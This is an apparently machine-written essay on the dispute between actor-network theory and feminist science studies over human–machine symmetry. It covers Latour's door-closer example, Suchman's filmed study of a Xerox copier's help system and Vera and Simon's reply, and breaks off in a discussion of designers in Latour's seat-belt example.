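# Human–machine asymmetry in feminist science studies: the dispute with actor-network theory and its bearing on AI risk

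## What does actor-network theory mean by treating humans and machines symmetrically?

Actor-network theory is an approach in the social study of science and technology that describes people and things in the same terms. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed it from the 1980s at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, a research group at the Paris School of Mines, working closely with the British sociologist John Law. In their accounts, a laboratory or a power company consists of people, instruments, buildings, chemicals and documents, and what any one of these can do depends on its connections with the rest. They call the policy of describing them all alike "generalised symmetry".

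Some scholars who share much of the policy's outlook have resisted it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied people using office machines, agrees that people and machines make each other what they are. But she denies that they do so in the same way or are equally responsible for the results, drawing on feminist scholars of science such as Donna Haraway and Karen Barad. The two sides disagree about what agency, the capacity for action, consists of and whether it lies in a person, in a machine or in the arrangement that joins them. The early examples were door springs and photocopiers, and the same questions now arise over AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction.

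### From beliefs to things

Symmetry entered science studies as a rule about beliefs. Sociologists of knowledge had long looked for social causes only when people were wrong. They would give a social explanation for belief in flying saucers but not for knowledge of black holes, which seemed to need no explanation beyond being true. David Bloor, of the Edinburgh school, rejected this double standard in a 1976 book, arguing that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Latour (1993) sees merit in this rule in *We Have Never Been Modern*. He argues that it had become far too easy to explain error by ideology, madness or the unconscious, and that most such explanations turn out to be worth little when sociologists have to apply them to Darwin as well.

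He objects that Bloor stopped using nature to explain why people believe what they do, but still used society to explain it, as though society itself needed no explanation. To remedy this, Callon generalised the rule in a 1986 paper. Analysts may not use external reality to explain society, or power games to explain the facts of nature, and they may not switch between the two when it suits them. They have to start between nature and society and trace how both human and nonhuman properties are attributed.

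This is a bigger step than the word "generalised" suggests, because a reader can accept that truth and error need the same kinds of cause and still think that all the causes are human. Callon and Latour therefore need a separate reason for including things in the account of society, and the best one comes from a study of baboons. The primatologist Shirley Strum watched a troop whose members had only grooming, alliances and threats to hold their relations together, and had to work at those relations constantly. *Reassembling the social* (Latour, 2005) argues that human hierarchies last much longer because people have shifted the work of maintaining them onto things that do not sleep or break down so easily. Crediting that durability to "society" only renames what needed explaining. The argument is good evidence that objects matter to social order, but it does not show that anyone should describe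 them in the vocabulary used for people. The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked Callon and Latour on that point in 1992.

### The door-closer

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) illustrates the idea with an extended example. On a freezing February day, a handwritten notice on the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a Paris building that housed a centre for the history of science, read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". In French, a groom is an automatic door-closer, named after a trademark. The notice raises the question of what the groom had been doing before it stopped.

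Latour works out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do in its absence. Without a hinged door, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again, instead of just giving the door a gentle push. He calls this conversion of a large effort into a small one *delegation*, because the carpenter has handed the work over to the hinge.

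Even when a door has hinges, visitors do not shut it behind them. The centre could hire a porter to close it after everybody who passes. It would then have to discipline one employee instead of hundreds of visitors. But the job is dull and badly paid, and even a porter who has been reliable for two months may wander off the next day and leave the door open. A hinge needs to be fitted once and oiled occasionally, whereas the centre has to keep the porter at his post every day.

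The centre could instead fit a spring, which shuts the door at any hour and in any weather and needs no wages. But the spring slams the door, so people have to get through quickly without following too closely behind anyone. Regulars learn how to do this, but strangers get bloody noses when the door hits them. Because the mechanism is crude, it works only with skilled users, so part of the porter's skill has passed to the visitors. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on its users *prescription*, a term he takes from his colleague Madeleine Akrich.

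A hydraulic piston stops the door from slamming into people's noses. It stores some of the energy of each person who pushes the door open and releases it slowly to close the door. But everyone who enters must now be strong enough to push against the piston, and Latour reports that neither his small nephews nor his grandmother could get in unaided. Furniture removers and others with full hands also have trouble because the door won't stay open. At La Halle aux Cuirs, the piston kept working but the spring failed, and somebody wrote a notice after the cold came in.

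The hinge, spring, piston and porter in this story are all *actants*. Latour defines an actant as anything that acts. In another version of his definition, an actant can be anything, as long as someone grants it to be the source of an action. Jarvis and Buckmaster cite this second version in *Glossary*, and it is the one Suchman objects to. Neither version mentions intentions or requires a body or a mind.

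Delegation can also move tasks from things to people. Drivers, for example, absorb the car manual until they no longer need it, which moves a skill from paper into a body. Writing about the robotics of 1992, Latour remarks that specialists had given up on total automation after learning from experience that many skills are better left with people.

### Three things that symmetry might mean

The story of the door is compatible with at least three theses, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

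On the most cautious reading, symmetry is a rule of description. *Artifacts as Social Agents* (Brey 2005) presents it as a methodological principle on which the analyst gives social, natural and technical elements a similar explanatory role and uses one vocabulary for all of them. Lecture notes from UBC (2019) quote a 1996 passage in which Latour writes that presenting an actor as human, as a collective or as mere matter takes the same work of attribution, although the effects will be different. An analyst who follows the rule can still find any amount of difference between people and things. In the door example, comparing the porter and the hinge in the same terms shows how unlike they are in upkeep. The rule forbids deciding beforehand, and for good, which competences belong to people and which to things.

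On a stronger reading, symmetry is a claim about what exists, namely that no actant has its powers by itself. Brey illustrates this with a traffic light, whose ability to direct traffic belongs to a network made up of the lamp, the cables that feed it, the road surface, and drivers who have learned to stop at red. Without that network, the light could not direct traffic. The same would hold for human abilities. A tenant's ability to get into her house, for example, would belong to her together with a key, a lock and a landlord.

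Symmetry can also be taken to mean that people and things are equals, either in having the same powers or in deserving the same regard. Critics did not invent this reading, which has some basis in Latour's essay on the door. He asks there whether mechanical grooms are not "our brethren", accuses sociologists of discriminating between the human and the inhuman, and says that no human is as relentlessly moral as a machine. Some of this is written for effect. Latour writes in the voice of a technologist, and admits halfway through that he made this narrator up.

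In *Reassembling the social* (2005), Latour denies that actor-network theory sets up "some absurd 'symmetry between humans and non-humans'". For him, being symmetric only means not imposing in advance a false asymmetry between intentional human action and a material world of causes. He says he dropped most of the geometrical language because it led people to think he wanted to keep nature and society and study them side by side, when he wanted to abandon both. He accepts that people and objects differ, noting that even two-month-old babies can tell them apart, but he objects to using the difference to separate two kinds of science. He also doesn't claim that objects determine what people do. He thinks they can play many roles between causing an action and having no part in it, such as allowing, encouraging, suggesting or blocking it.

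The same book contains a better argument against the equality reading, based on delegation. People install a lock because it works even when tenants are forgetful. More generally, they delegate tasks to things because things act differently from people, and a theory that treated the two as alike could not explain why delegation is useful.

So Latour rejects equality and accepts the rule of description. His position on the claim about what exists is less clear. The professor in a dialogue in the book calls actor-network theory a method, "and mostly a negative one at that", which doesn't specify the shape of whatever it describes. But elsewhere in the book Latour does make claims about the shape of the world. He calls the division between the material and the social an artefact, and he counts anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs as an actor. The most natural reading of these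 statements together is that he accepts a modest thesis about what exists (the material and the social are not separate realms, and capacities depend on connections) and leaves open how much the things that exist differ from one another.

Brey argues that even the modest version limits what an analyst can say. An analyst who uses one vocabulary for everything cannot distinguish physical force from the force of a symbol, although people resist a machine by disabling it and a symbol by answering with another symbol. The analyst also cannot single out human beings as oppressed or morally responsible without saying the same of the machines. Brey proposes keeping the distinction between the physical and the social and using both to explain events.

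Latour's essay uses the same verb, "discriminate", for the exclusion of people and of animals. The hydraulic door discriminates against the very young and the very old. Near the end of the essay, Latour describes a Berlin lock that holds the door open if someone turns the key before closing it, and remarks that it does not even discriminate against nonhumans, since a dog can now walk in. As Latour could point out, nothing stops the analyst from adding that excluding a grandmother is an injustice and excluding a dog is not, but that judgment comes from outside the shared vocabulary, and generalised symmetry does not help the analyst make it.

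### Purification and translation

Suchman borrows the terms "translation" and "purification" from Latour, who uses the first in two senses. In the essay on the door, "translation" is a synonym for delegation. In *We Have Never Been Modern*, it covers any practice that mixes people and things into new combinations, which Latour calls hybrids. "Purification" is the opposite practice of sorting the world into two separate zones, one for human beings and one for nonhumans.

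His example is a newspaper report on the hole in the ozone layer. The story runs from the chemistry of the upper atmosphere to aerosol cans, the assembly lines of chemical firms, heads of state, and ecologists who talk about the rights of future generations. These are all connected, and he calls linking them translation. Yet the newspaper still has separate headings for science, politics and economics, and specialists will each cut out the piece that belongs to their discipline, a separation he calls purification.

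Latour claims that modern societies describe themselves as having separated nature from society while producing hybrids of the two faster than any other society has. He suspects that hybrids multiply so quickly because nobody has to account for them officially. He calls this hypothesis crude, and it is hard to see how one would test it. He wants societies to recognize hybrids officially so that they can slow and regulate their spread.

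The usual objection to the notice on the door is a small example of purification. Most sociologists would say that the groom is merely broken, and that writing that it is on strike projects a human trait onto a cold mechanism. Latour asks who gave them the authority to say where delegation ends and projection begins. He considers the groom anthropomorphic in three ways: people made it, it stands in for a person, and it shapes the conduct of whoever passes. One can accept all three and still doubt that a door-closer withholds its labour, and the critics develop this kind of doubt.

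### The critics

The critics come from three neighbouring lines of work. Ethnomethodology is the study of how people make their actions intelligible to each other from moment to moment, for instance by taking turns in conversation. Its practitioners ask whether a machine takes part in that work or only triggers it. Research on situated action examines how people get things done in circumstances that no plan fully anticipates. Suchman's study of photocopier users belongs to both. Feminist technoscience, the field of Haraway and Barad, examines how the boundaries between human, animal and machine come about, and who gains or loses by where they fall. None of these critics wants to return to the view that people act and things are passive, which sets them apart from opponents who find talk of acting objects confused.

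The two camps also draw on each other's work. *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020), edited by Blok, Farías and Roberts, includes a chapter on why the theory needs Haraway for thinking about gendered bodies, and another on what would happen if it pursued care instead of agnosticism. Latour had been reading Suchman since the start. In his essay on the door, he describes the graded notices on a photocopier, some addressed to anyone who can add paper and others only to a technician, and refers readers to her 1987 book for an account of such a setting.

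## What did Suchman's photocopier study find?

In the early 1980s, support staff for a large Xerox photocopier passed on a complaint from customers that it was "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Lucy Suchman was then working on a doctorate in anthropology at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which is best known for its part in developing the personal computer (Duguid, *On rereading*, 2013). She spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users try to work the copier from written instructions. They were visibly confused, and so was she. She concluded that the complaint was fair and that she would need video recordings to explain it.

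*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) reports the filmed study that followed. Suchman submitted the work to Berkeley as a dissertation in 1984, Xerox issued it as a technical report in 1985, and a book with the same title came out in 1987.

### A copier with a plan

Unlike the office machines, the copier in the films had a computer running an "expert help system". Expert systems were programs that applied a set of rules about one subject to the case at hand. This one told people how to make copies, and its designer hoped to improve on the manual by giving each instruction when the user needed it.

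The program first asked the user about her originals and the copies she wanted. It used her answers to identify the job, then displayed the plan for that job a few instructions at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. Once the sensors detected it, the next screen appeared.

After each change, the program went to the final step of the plan and checked whether the copier was ready for it. If a condition was not met, it went back to the step that would meet it and displayed that step's instructions. This worked well for two users who found that their original was larger than standard paper and started again with the reduction feature switched on. The cover was still closed from their first attempt, so the program skipped the instructions for placing the document and went straight to the start button.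 A person helping them would have skipped those steps because she remembered the first attempt, but the program had no record of it and could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

The same method failed on a longer job. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so anyone starting with a bound journal had to work in two stages. Users first opened a large assembly called the Bound Document Aid and copied the journal page by page to make one loose set. They then put that set into an automatic feeder, which produced the two-sided copies. One pair had made their loose set, but the two-sided copies came out in the wrong order, so they decided to repeat the second stage. They thought of themselves as still copying a journal, so they left the job description unchanged. The program displayed instructions to open the Bound Document Aid and start from the journal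 again. One of them raised and lowered it, saying "Maybe it'll think we're done". Suchman points out that this would have worked if they had opened and closed the smaller cover inside. In the end they changed the job description to show that the document was not bound.

The designer had built the program on a theory then common in cognitive science, that people act by forming plans and carrying them out, and that understanding someone means recognising their plan. Suchman's alternative is *situated action*, in which people work out what to do in the circumstances they are in, using plans as one resource. On her account, plans do not cause what people do.

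She introduces the contrast with two ways of navigating at sea, taken from an article by Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, starts with a destination but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, though he cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks all action is like the Trukese navigator's, including the European's. A plan leaves out most of what a person does to carry it out. People tend not to notice this because they later describe what they did in the plan's terms.

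### Filming the users

Suchman filmed people who had never used the system. The designers intended it to be self-explanatory, so beginners were a reasonable test. Beginners also have to work out what an instruction refers to, which experienced users do too smoothly for an observer to see. She gave the beginners tasks she knew caused trouble for new users and left them alone, a procedure she describes as "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation".

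Suchman encouraged people to come in pairs. Two people sharing a job that either could do alone have to keep telling each other, and so the researcher, what they think is going on. She did not treat the tapes as a statistical sample. Her extracts carry tape numbers, and some exchanges appear twice under different numbers, so the two dozen or so extracts in the main analysis seem to come from perhaps half a dozen recordings.

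Suchman set out each transcript in four columns to compare the users' side of the interaction with the machine's. The first column holds what the users said and did that the machine could not register, and the second holds the few actions that it could. The third records what the machine did that the users could see, and the fourth gives the designer's reason for it. Only the two middle columns show what was available to both the users and the machine.

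One pair had placed a journal on the glass and now had to slide a small document cover over it. The cover was inside the Bound Document Aid.

| Users' actions the machine could not register | Users' actions it could register | Effects the users could see | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | The screen tells them to slide the document cover left until it latches | The user should now close the document cover |
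| One reads this aloud, checks the diagram and decides that the cover is the whole Bound Document Aid. The other objects that "it said left" | | | |
| | They close the Bound Document Aid | | |
| | | The screen tells them to open the Bound Document Aid | A bound document needs the aid open, and it is closed |
| One says that they must have done it right. The other laughs and says "I just banged it down" | | | |

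The first column clearly shows that the users picked the wrong part, and that one of them half noticed. But the second column shows only the closing of the Bound Document Aid, which returned the copier to its state two instructions earlier. The program responded to that state correctly by its own rules. The users took the new screen to mean that they had got the last step right.

Suchman says she will treat the machine as acting on the resources of its situation, just as the users act on theirs, without ascribing intentions to it. This is close to the rule of description that Callon and Latour recommend, and on the whole it serves her well, because the differences between the two sides emerge from the comparison. But the grid is less even-handed than it looks. The users' outer column holds what they were thinking at the time, while the machine's holds what a designer had thought beforehand.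 Someone committed to symmetry could say that the designer is a third party who needs a separate column. Adding one would leave only sensors and rules on the machine's side, which would make the difference between the users and the machine larger.

### Why nobody corrected the mistake

When people misunderstand each other in conversation, they can often notice and correct the mistake as they talk. Sociologists who study recorded talk call this *repair*. In a medical interview that Suchman quotes, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, adding that his feet don't hurt but they do swell sometimes. The doctor realises that the patient doesn't know the word and explains that it means the heart beating very fast, and the patient answers again. The patient didn't know he had misunderstood, and the doctor could correct the mistake only because the answer revealed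 it.

The copier's users applied the habits of conversation to the machine. They assumed that a new instruction meant they had followed the last one correctly, and that if nothing happened, they hadn't finished. These assumptions often helped them. One pair removed papers from the wrong tray, waited about fifteen seconds, decided from the silence that it was still their turn, and found the right tray.

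When an instruction reappeared, the users thought either that they should repeat the step or that they had done it badly. Both interpretations were wrong in the case of the cover, where the users had cancelled an earlier step by closing the wrong part, and the screen was showing the instruction for that step again. Suchman says this kind of loop does not occur between people, so the users had no experience to help them recognise it.

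Several users got caught in it. One pair retried each instruction and came across the right part by chance ("Oh, here's the document cover!"). Another pair decided that the machine must be about to copy by itself, and waited. When nothing happened, they read the explanatory text on the screen and inferred that their document was badly placed on the glass. They were assuming that the machine could detect the document's position, which it could not.

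### The false alarm and the garden path

Suchman names two kinds of trouble that the machine could not detect. In a *false alarm*, users have done everything correctly but think something has gone wrong. One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page on the glass, and a single sheet came out. This was correct, because they were still making the loose set of pages that would go into the feeder. But they did not know the job had two stages. One said they were supposed to have five copies and had only got one, and the other asked what they should do then. The screen displayed an instruction to remove the original and continue, which made sense only to someone who knew that one copy was correct. Both users studied it for a long time.

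The users had misunderstood the procedure, but they wrongly thought the machine had misunderstood them. The machine could not detect their mistake. Later on the same tape, they finished a pass and waited eleven seconds for the other four copies to appear. They then decided they would have to go through the whole procedure five times.

In a *garden path*, conversely, the users have made a mistake that neither they nor the machine detects. Another pair wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. The feeder was supposed to take all the pages at once, but they put in only the first, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. The sensors detected paper in the feeder, which was all the program required. When the users followed the on-screen instruction to press start, the machine made four copies of page one.

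One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knows the machine would recognize the mistake from this question, but it belongs in the first column because the machine could not register it. The program had displayed an instruction to remove the original when the job was done. They took out the first page and put in the second. The sensors again detected an original in the feeder, so the program repeated the instruction. One of them replied that she had moved the original and put in the second one. She had taken the instruction to clear the feeder as confirmation that she should feed in the pages one by one.

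In the false alarm, the users knew they were stuck and might have asked for help. On the garden path they had no reason to, because every response from the machine made them more confident in the wrong procedure.

### What each side lacked

The study found that both the users and the machine lacked information about each other, not that the people were competent and the machine was not. The users did not know the plan that controlled the screen and had to guess it from the instructions. They also could not tell which of their actions the machine had registered. The machine had no access to what the users said or looked at, what they had done earlier, or most of what they did with their hands.

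But the users could try to make up for what they lacked by rereading an instruction, noticing a silence, trying the step again or asking each other. The machine could not, because in the cases that mattered a misunderstanding produced the same sensor readings as correct use. Its lack of access to the situation therefore caused mistakes and also kept it from helping to repair them.

Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, reprints a 1986 talk in which she calls this "a fundamental asymmetry" in the means each side has of making sense of their shared situation. She distinguishes it from the inequality between a doctor and a patient. In medical interviews the doctor asks nearly all the questions, but both can still use the resources of ordinary conversation when they misunderstand each other, as they did over the palpitations. The copier and its users had no similar way to resolve misunderstandings.

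In the same talk she cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA worked largely by hiding its lack of understanding. Weizenbaum thought that a program would have to start revealing its misunderstandings before people could converse with it effectively. The copier was worse off than ELIZA because its program could not detect misunderstandings, let alone reveal them.

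One of the studies that Suchman reviews suggests that the machine needed more than better sight and hearing. Burke compared ways of telling an apprentice how to assemble a toy water pump. Instructors who could see the apprentice gave short descriptions and watched what happened. Instructors on the telephone could see nothing, but they listened to the apprentice repeat and confirm the instructions, and adjusted what they said. Instructors who recorded a tape had no such feedback, and they tended to over-explain to head off problems. Burke found that the chance to interact mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. An instructor who can't see can still repair misunderstandings if she receives responses that show whether the other person has understood.

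### What one copier can support

A single case can show how and why a design fails, and Suchman's does this well. The grid lets readers trace each misunderstanding to the action the machine failed to register, and check her interpretation against the users' own words. The case also rules out the easiest explanation, that the designer forgot to warn people. The first screen gave an overview of the two-stage job, and the loading instruction said to put in all the pages at once, but the machine could not detect that these warnings had failed.

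The study cannot show how often such troubles occur, because Suchman chose tasks for the problems they caused and people who had never seen the system. She did not set out to test whether the help system was better or worse than the written instructions, which had also confused people. The extracts do not show how experienced users would have managed.

In her abstract, Suchman draws a conclusion that extends well beyond the copier. She concludes that cognitive science has trouble explaining purposeful action because it substitutes plans for actions, and representations of a situation for its actual circumstances. A study of one machine can illustrate that claim but can hardly establish it. Most of the support comes from a general argument about instructions, which she takes from Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology. He argued that however detailed an instruction is, someone still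 has to fit it to the objects in front of them.

This is a good argument against relying on instructions alone, but it doesn't establish which kinds of system could do the fitting. Suchman lists three limits on a machine's ability to respond to what people actually do: it may lack access to their actions, be unable to infer what the actions mean, or be unable to construct a suitable reply. The copier had so little access to its users' actions that we can learn very little about the other two limits from the films. A machine with cameras and microphones might have failed on those as well, but someone would have to build one to find out.

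### Vera and Simon's objection

The best-known reply to Suchman is *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993), which argues that the kind of action she describes is fully compatible with the theory she criticises. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research and had spent decades building programs that simulate human thought.

That theory holds that an intelligent system works by manipulating symbols. A symbol is a pattern that the system can store, compare with other patterns and use to refer to something. It need not be a word, and the system need not be conscious of it. Perception turns what reaches the senses into symbols, and other symbols set off movements. Vera and Simon suggest, for example, that an experienced driver on a bend is applying a learned rule, roughly "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", even though steering without thinking about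 the wheel might look like action with no internal model. The rule is simple only because a great deal of unconscious processing has already turned the light on the driver's retinas into the symbol for a left-hand curve.

Vera and Simon also think that Suchman underrates plans. Her 1987 book describes someone planning a canoe route through rapids. When it comes to handling the boat, she writes, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on whatever skills you have. Vera and Simon reply that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and add that stunt performers say 99 per cent of the work is in the planning. More importantly, they deny that most plans are fixed sequences of actions. They say most are strategies for choosing each step using current information, and a good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe drifts off course.

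This is a fair criticism of the passage about the canoe. It is less fair to her overall position, because they take her to say that plans have no causal relation to what people do. The 1985 text says that plans do not *determine* the course of action, so they could still influence it. Vera and Simon acknowledge in a footnote that on the same page of the book she allows that a plan can set the initial conditions for what follows, though they call her discussion contradictory at best.

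Suchman replied in the same volume of *Cognitive Science* with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (Suchman 1993). She holds that plans are products of situated action and resources for it, but do not control it. In her 2021 afterword, she corrects the common misreading that people improvise only when their plans fail. She argues that carrying out a plan takes abilities the plan cannot fully specify, even when everything goes as planned. Clancey (1993) defended the situated approach on different grounds in *Situated Action*, also in that volume. He accused Vera and Simon of making a category error by assuming that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read.

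Vera and Simon could accept most of what Suchman says about plans. If a plan is a strategy for responding to circumstances, then of course it leaves the details until the circumstances arrive. They seem to me—

on this point at least—to be right, and nothing in the films counts against them. The copier did not fail because its program used symbols. It failed because so little of what the users did ever became a symbol that the program could use.

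It is easy to give the copier the rule "if the user has misunderstood, explain again". The hard part is recognising that the user has misunderstood, just as the hard part in the driving example is recognising the curve. Vera and Simon admit that artificial intelligence had managed that kind of perception "only with great difficulty".

They also argue that all effective interaction, even between people, requires learning. Their target is the hope of building computers that anyone can use at first sight, but the point applies to the copier too. Some of what Suchman filmed was surely the ordinary confusion of beginners, which a week's practice would have cured. But practice would have changed only the users, and the machine would still have accepted one page in the feeder as a complete document.

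In 2021 Suchman wrote that her argument still held, and that relating plans to circumstances remained a "profound, and unsolved, problem" for computational machines. That claim is about what engineers have built so far, so they could refute it by building a machine that solves the problem. Evidence on how language models handle misunderstanding is therefore directly relevant.

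## How does Suchman argue from mutual dependence to asymmetry?

About ten years after her book on the copier, Suchman returned to the question of machine agency because she was dissatisfied with her earlier answer. *Human/Machine Reconsidered* (Suchman, 1998) appeared in the bulletin of the Japanese Cognitive Science Society, and she later revised it. In it, she says she wants to rethink the basis for the boundary between people and machines without moving it very far, starting with what was wrong in her own earlier position. She developed the argument in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (Suchman, 2007), which reprints the 1987 book with several new chapters.

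### The humanist trap

Suchman originally complained that artificial intelligence researchers argued in a circle. They built machines around a theory of reasoning taken from cognitive science, then presented the machines as models of how people think. She challenged this argument by showing how much of human action the theory left out.

In the 1998 essay she admits that this led her into a classic humanist trap. Humanism, in this sense, locates capacities such as intelligence in the individual human being. By reclaiming intelligence for people, she had still treated it as a possession and disputed only who had it.

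Suchman's confession is a little too harsh on the copier study, because the trap she describes is easier to find in her general claims about purposeful action than in her analysis of the films. Xerox's advertisement for the machine showed a figure in a scientist's white coat and assured customers that they only had to press the green button. Yet the scientists and engineers Suchman filmed at PARC struggled to use it. She concluded that they had plenty of technical sophistication but did not know this machine. Their ability failed them with an unfamiliar photocopier, which suggests that it was not a property of the engineers alone. In a conversation published as Gross and Suchman (2021), she says that she had always thought about human–machine interaction "much more relationally" than her colleagues in cognitive science did.

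Suchman left the 1987 text almost untouched in the new edition because she thought its argument still held. Suchman (2021) describes her aim since the 1980s as slowing down the "facile claims" made about the intelligent machine, including the claim that it is kin to human beings. She wanted a way to resist those claims that did not depend on intelligence being a human possession.

Actor-network theory offered Suchman part of what she needed, since it treats the capacity for action as an effect of people's relations with things. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she calls studies in this tradition potentially powerful allies of feminist work. So she has to explain how people and machines differ within a view of action that she largely shares with Callon and Latour.

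### The argument in steps

Her argument can be set out in six steps:

1. People and artefacts constitute each other. Each has its capacities through its relations with the other.
2. It does not follow that they do so in the same way, because a relation can be mutual without being symmetrical.
3. On Latour's definition, anything can be an actant, provided that others grant it to be the source of an action.
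4. Granting is something that somebody does.
5. Accounts of tasks delegated to artefacts imply designers and users, even when these people stay offstage.
6. Persons are the actants that conceive technological projects and set them going.

She concludes that people have a part in this process that artefacts do not.

One of the studies she cites, by the anthropologist Charles Goodwin, shows mutual constitution in practice. Archaeologists record the colour of soil by wetting some dirt on a trowel and holding it behind holes cut in the Munsell chart, a standard set of colour samples. The chart lets an archaeologist report a colour in terms that her colleagues share. But real dirt never quite matches the samples, so the chart is useful only to someone who has learned to judge the nearest one. The archaeologist and the chart each give the other a capacity it would not have alone, but only the archaeologist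 can find the other inadequate and ask for a change, such as a chart with more browns.

Suchman is right that mutual dependence does not imply equality. A woman becomes a mother by having a child, and the same event makes the child hers, but they do not do the same things for each other. But this only rules out an inference that Latour does not make, since he denies that his theory asserts any such symmetry. To show that there actually is an asymmetry, Suchman needs the steps about granting and initiating.

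### Who does the granting?

Suchman objects to Latour's definition of an actant in *On actor-network theory* (1997) as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". She asks who grants this activity.

Latour sometimes answers this question in a way that supports Suchman's argument. In the dialogue *On the Difficulty of Being an ANT* (Latour, 2005), a student asks whether he can use actor-network theory to study company executives. The professor replies that it depends "on what you yourself allow your actors (or rather, your actants) to do". On this answer, the analyst decides what the actors can do. A sociologist decides how much the door-closer does in her account, but the door-closer has no say in how much the sociologist does.

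Latour can reply that his definition contains an "or", so something that acts is an actant even if nobody grants it activity. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett quotes another of his definitions, which doesn't mention granting: an actant is "any entity that modifies another entity in a trial". We work out what such an entity can do from what it does. Frost that stiffens a door spring has modified it whether or not anybody grants that it has, so an observer who notices this discovers the frost's power rather than conferring it.

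If Latour relied on this definition alone, the step about granting would fail, but his 1997 article makes it awkward for him to do so. It describes actor-network theory as joining three things: a way of defining entities borrowed from semiotics (the study of how texts and signs produce meaning), a method for recording how entities are put together, and a claim about what exists. Latour thinks each has limits that can be overcome only by combining all three, so he can't easily give up the semiotic part when Suchman questions it and keep the claim about what exists. Her objection therefore works against the theory as the article presents it, though not against every version of it.

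A more serious problem for Suchman is that "granting" covers two different acts. A sociologist who writes that the spring closes the door *attributes* an action to it, while the carpenter who fits the spring *assigns* it a task. The spring would go on closing the door if every sociologist forgot about it, but it would not be there without the carpenter. Suchman's argument starts from attribution, which is what Latour's definition is about, and ends with designers who assign tasks. The shift is easy to miss because people do both in all the familiar cases.

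Attribution alone would not support Suchman's argument. Brey distinguishes three views of where an artefact's agency comes from: its own properties, the way people interpret it, or the network of people and things in which it is embedded. If machines had agency only because people attributed it to them, the second view would be correct, but neither Suchman nor Latour holds it. Her argument is stronger if we read "granting" as assignment throughout. The question is then who gives artefacts their tasks, which depends on what has happened in the world and cannot be settled by definition.

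### A historical difference

Suchman calls the difference between people and machines historical and cultural. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she writes that the boundaries between them are not naturally given but arise in particular historical ways and with particular consequences. Unlike someone who thinks humans are special by nature, she does not use a fact about human beings, such as consciousness or a particular kind of brain, to explain why people start projects and door springs do not.

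A difference can be historical and still have real force, as private property does when it keeps people out of houses. But calling the difference between humans and machines historical changes what Suchman has to show. Someone who believes in a fixed human nature can defend that belief without looking at any machine, whereas Suchman has to show, case by case, how people came to occupy one position and machines another. She takes this approach in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, where she asks when people distinguish humans from machines, how they do it, and what follows when they do, instead of arguing about machine agency from first principles. She takes the question "which differences matter, here?" from the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed.

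Her position also implies that the difference between people and machines could change, so it doesn't guarantee that people will always have the position they have now. Someone who believes humans are special by nature can promise that they will, at least for as long as no machine can acquire the special property.

This asymmetry is different from the one in the copier study, which concerned access to the situation. Cameras and microphones might narrow the gap in access a good deal without making the copier the initiator of anything. A designer may also initiate a machine without knowing what it is doing in somebody's office.

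The historical view creates a difficulty for Suchman's own premise that *persons* initiate technological projects. She shares the sociologist Monica Casper's worry, raised in 1994, that talk of "nonhuman agency" takes for granted how entities were sorted into human and nonhuman before the analysis began. This is a good objection to actor-network theory, whose proponents claim to start without the distinction but constantly write about nonhumans. But it applies just as well to Suchman's premise. Most people never initiate a technological project. If "person" is a historical category, we need to know which persons do, and what makes the others persons as well.

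Dawn Goodwin's 2004 thesis on anaesthesia, which Suchman also discusses, illustrates the difficulty. As a patient is anaesthetised, the work of sustaining her vital functions shifts step by step from her body to an arrangement of practitioners, machines and routines, and afterwards it shifts back. During the operation, the machines do more to keep her alive than she does, and she can initiate nothing. But she is still a person, and the arrangement exists for her sake. The surgical team would readily replace a faulty monitor, and their reason for treating the patient differently has nothing to do with who conceived the project.

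Suchman could answer that her claim concerns people as a group. On this reading, the initiators of technological projects have always been people, although few people are initiators. This version is the most defensible, and it suits a claim about history. But it leaves out much of what we might want an asymmetry between people and machines to explain, including why the patient matters when the monitor does not.

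The premise that persons are those who conceive and initiate is also in tension with Suchman's later work. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she wants to draw attention away from the heroic designer and towards the many people who adapt technologies as they use them. She also asks whether feminists should question the value that technologists place on innovation. The premise makes the heroic designer central again. She would do better to say that people conceive, adapt and look after technologies, because that would include far more people.

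### Are the designers in the world or only in the story?

Suchman says that accounts of delegation imply designers offstage. In one example from Latour's essay on the door, his car flashes a light and sounds an alarm until he buckles his seat belt. He imagines that "some devious engineer" might have gone further and connected the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the car would not start until he had fastened it. A policeman watching from outside could not tell a driver who buckles up out of habit from one whose car forces him to. Latour asks whether the morality in each case is in the car's wiring or the driver's nerves. Suchman would ask about the engineer, whom Latour mentions only briefly and without whom the car would have no sensor. Madeleine Akrich had made a similar point about artefacts in general. According to the chapter *Theory and Description*, she argued that designers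 place "scripts" in them that indicate how they are to function or be used.

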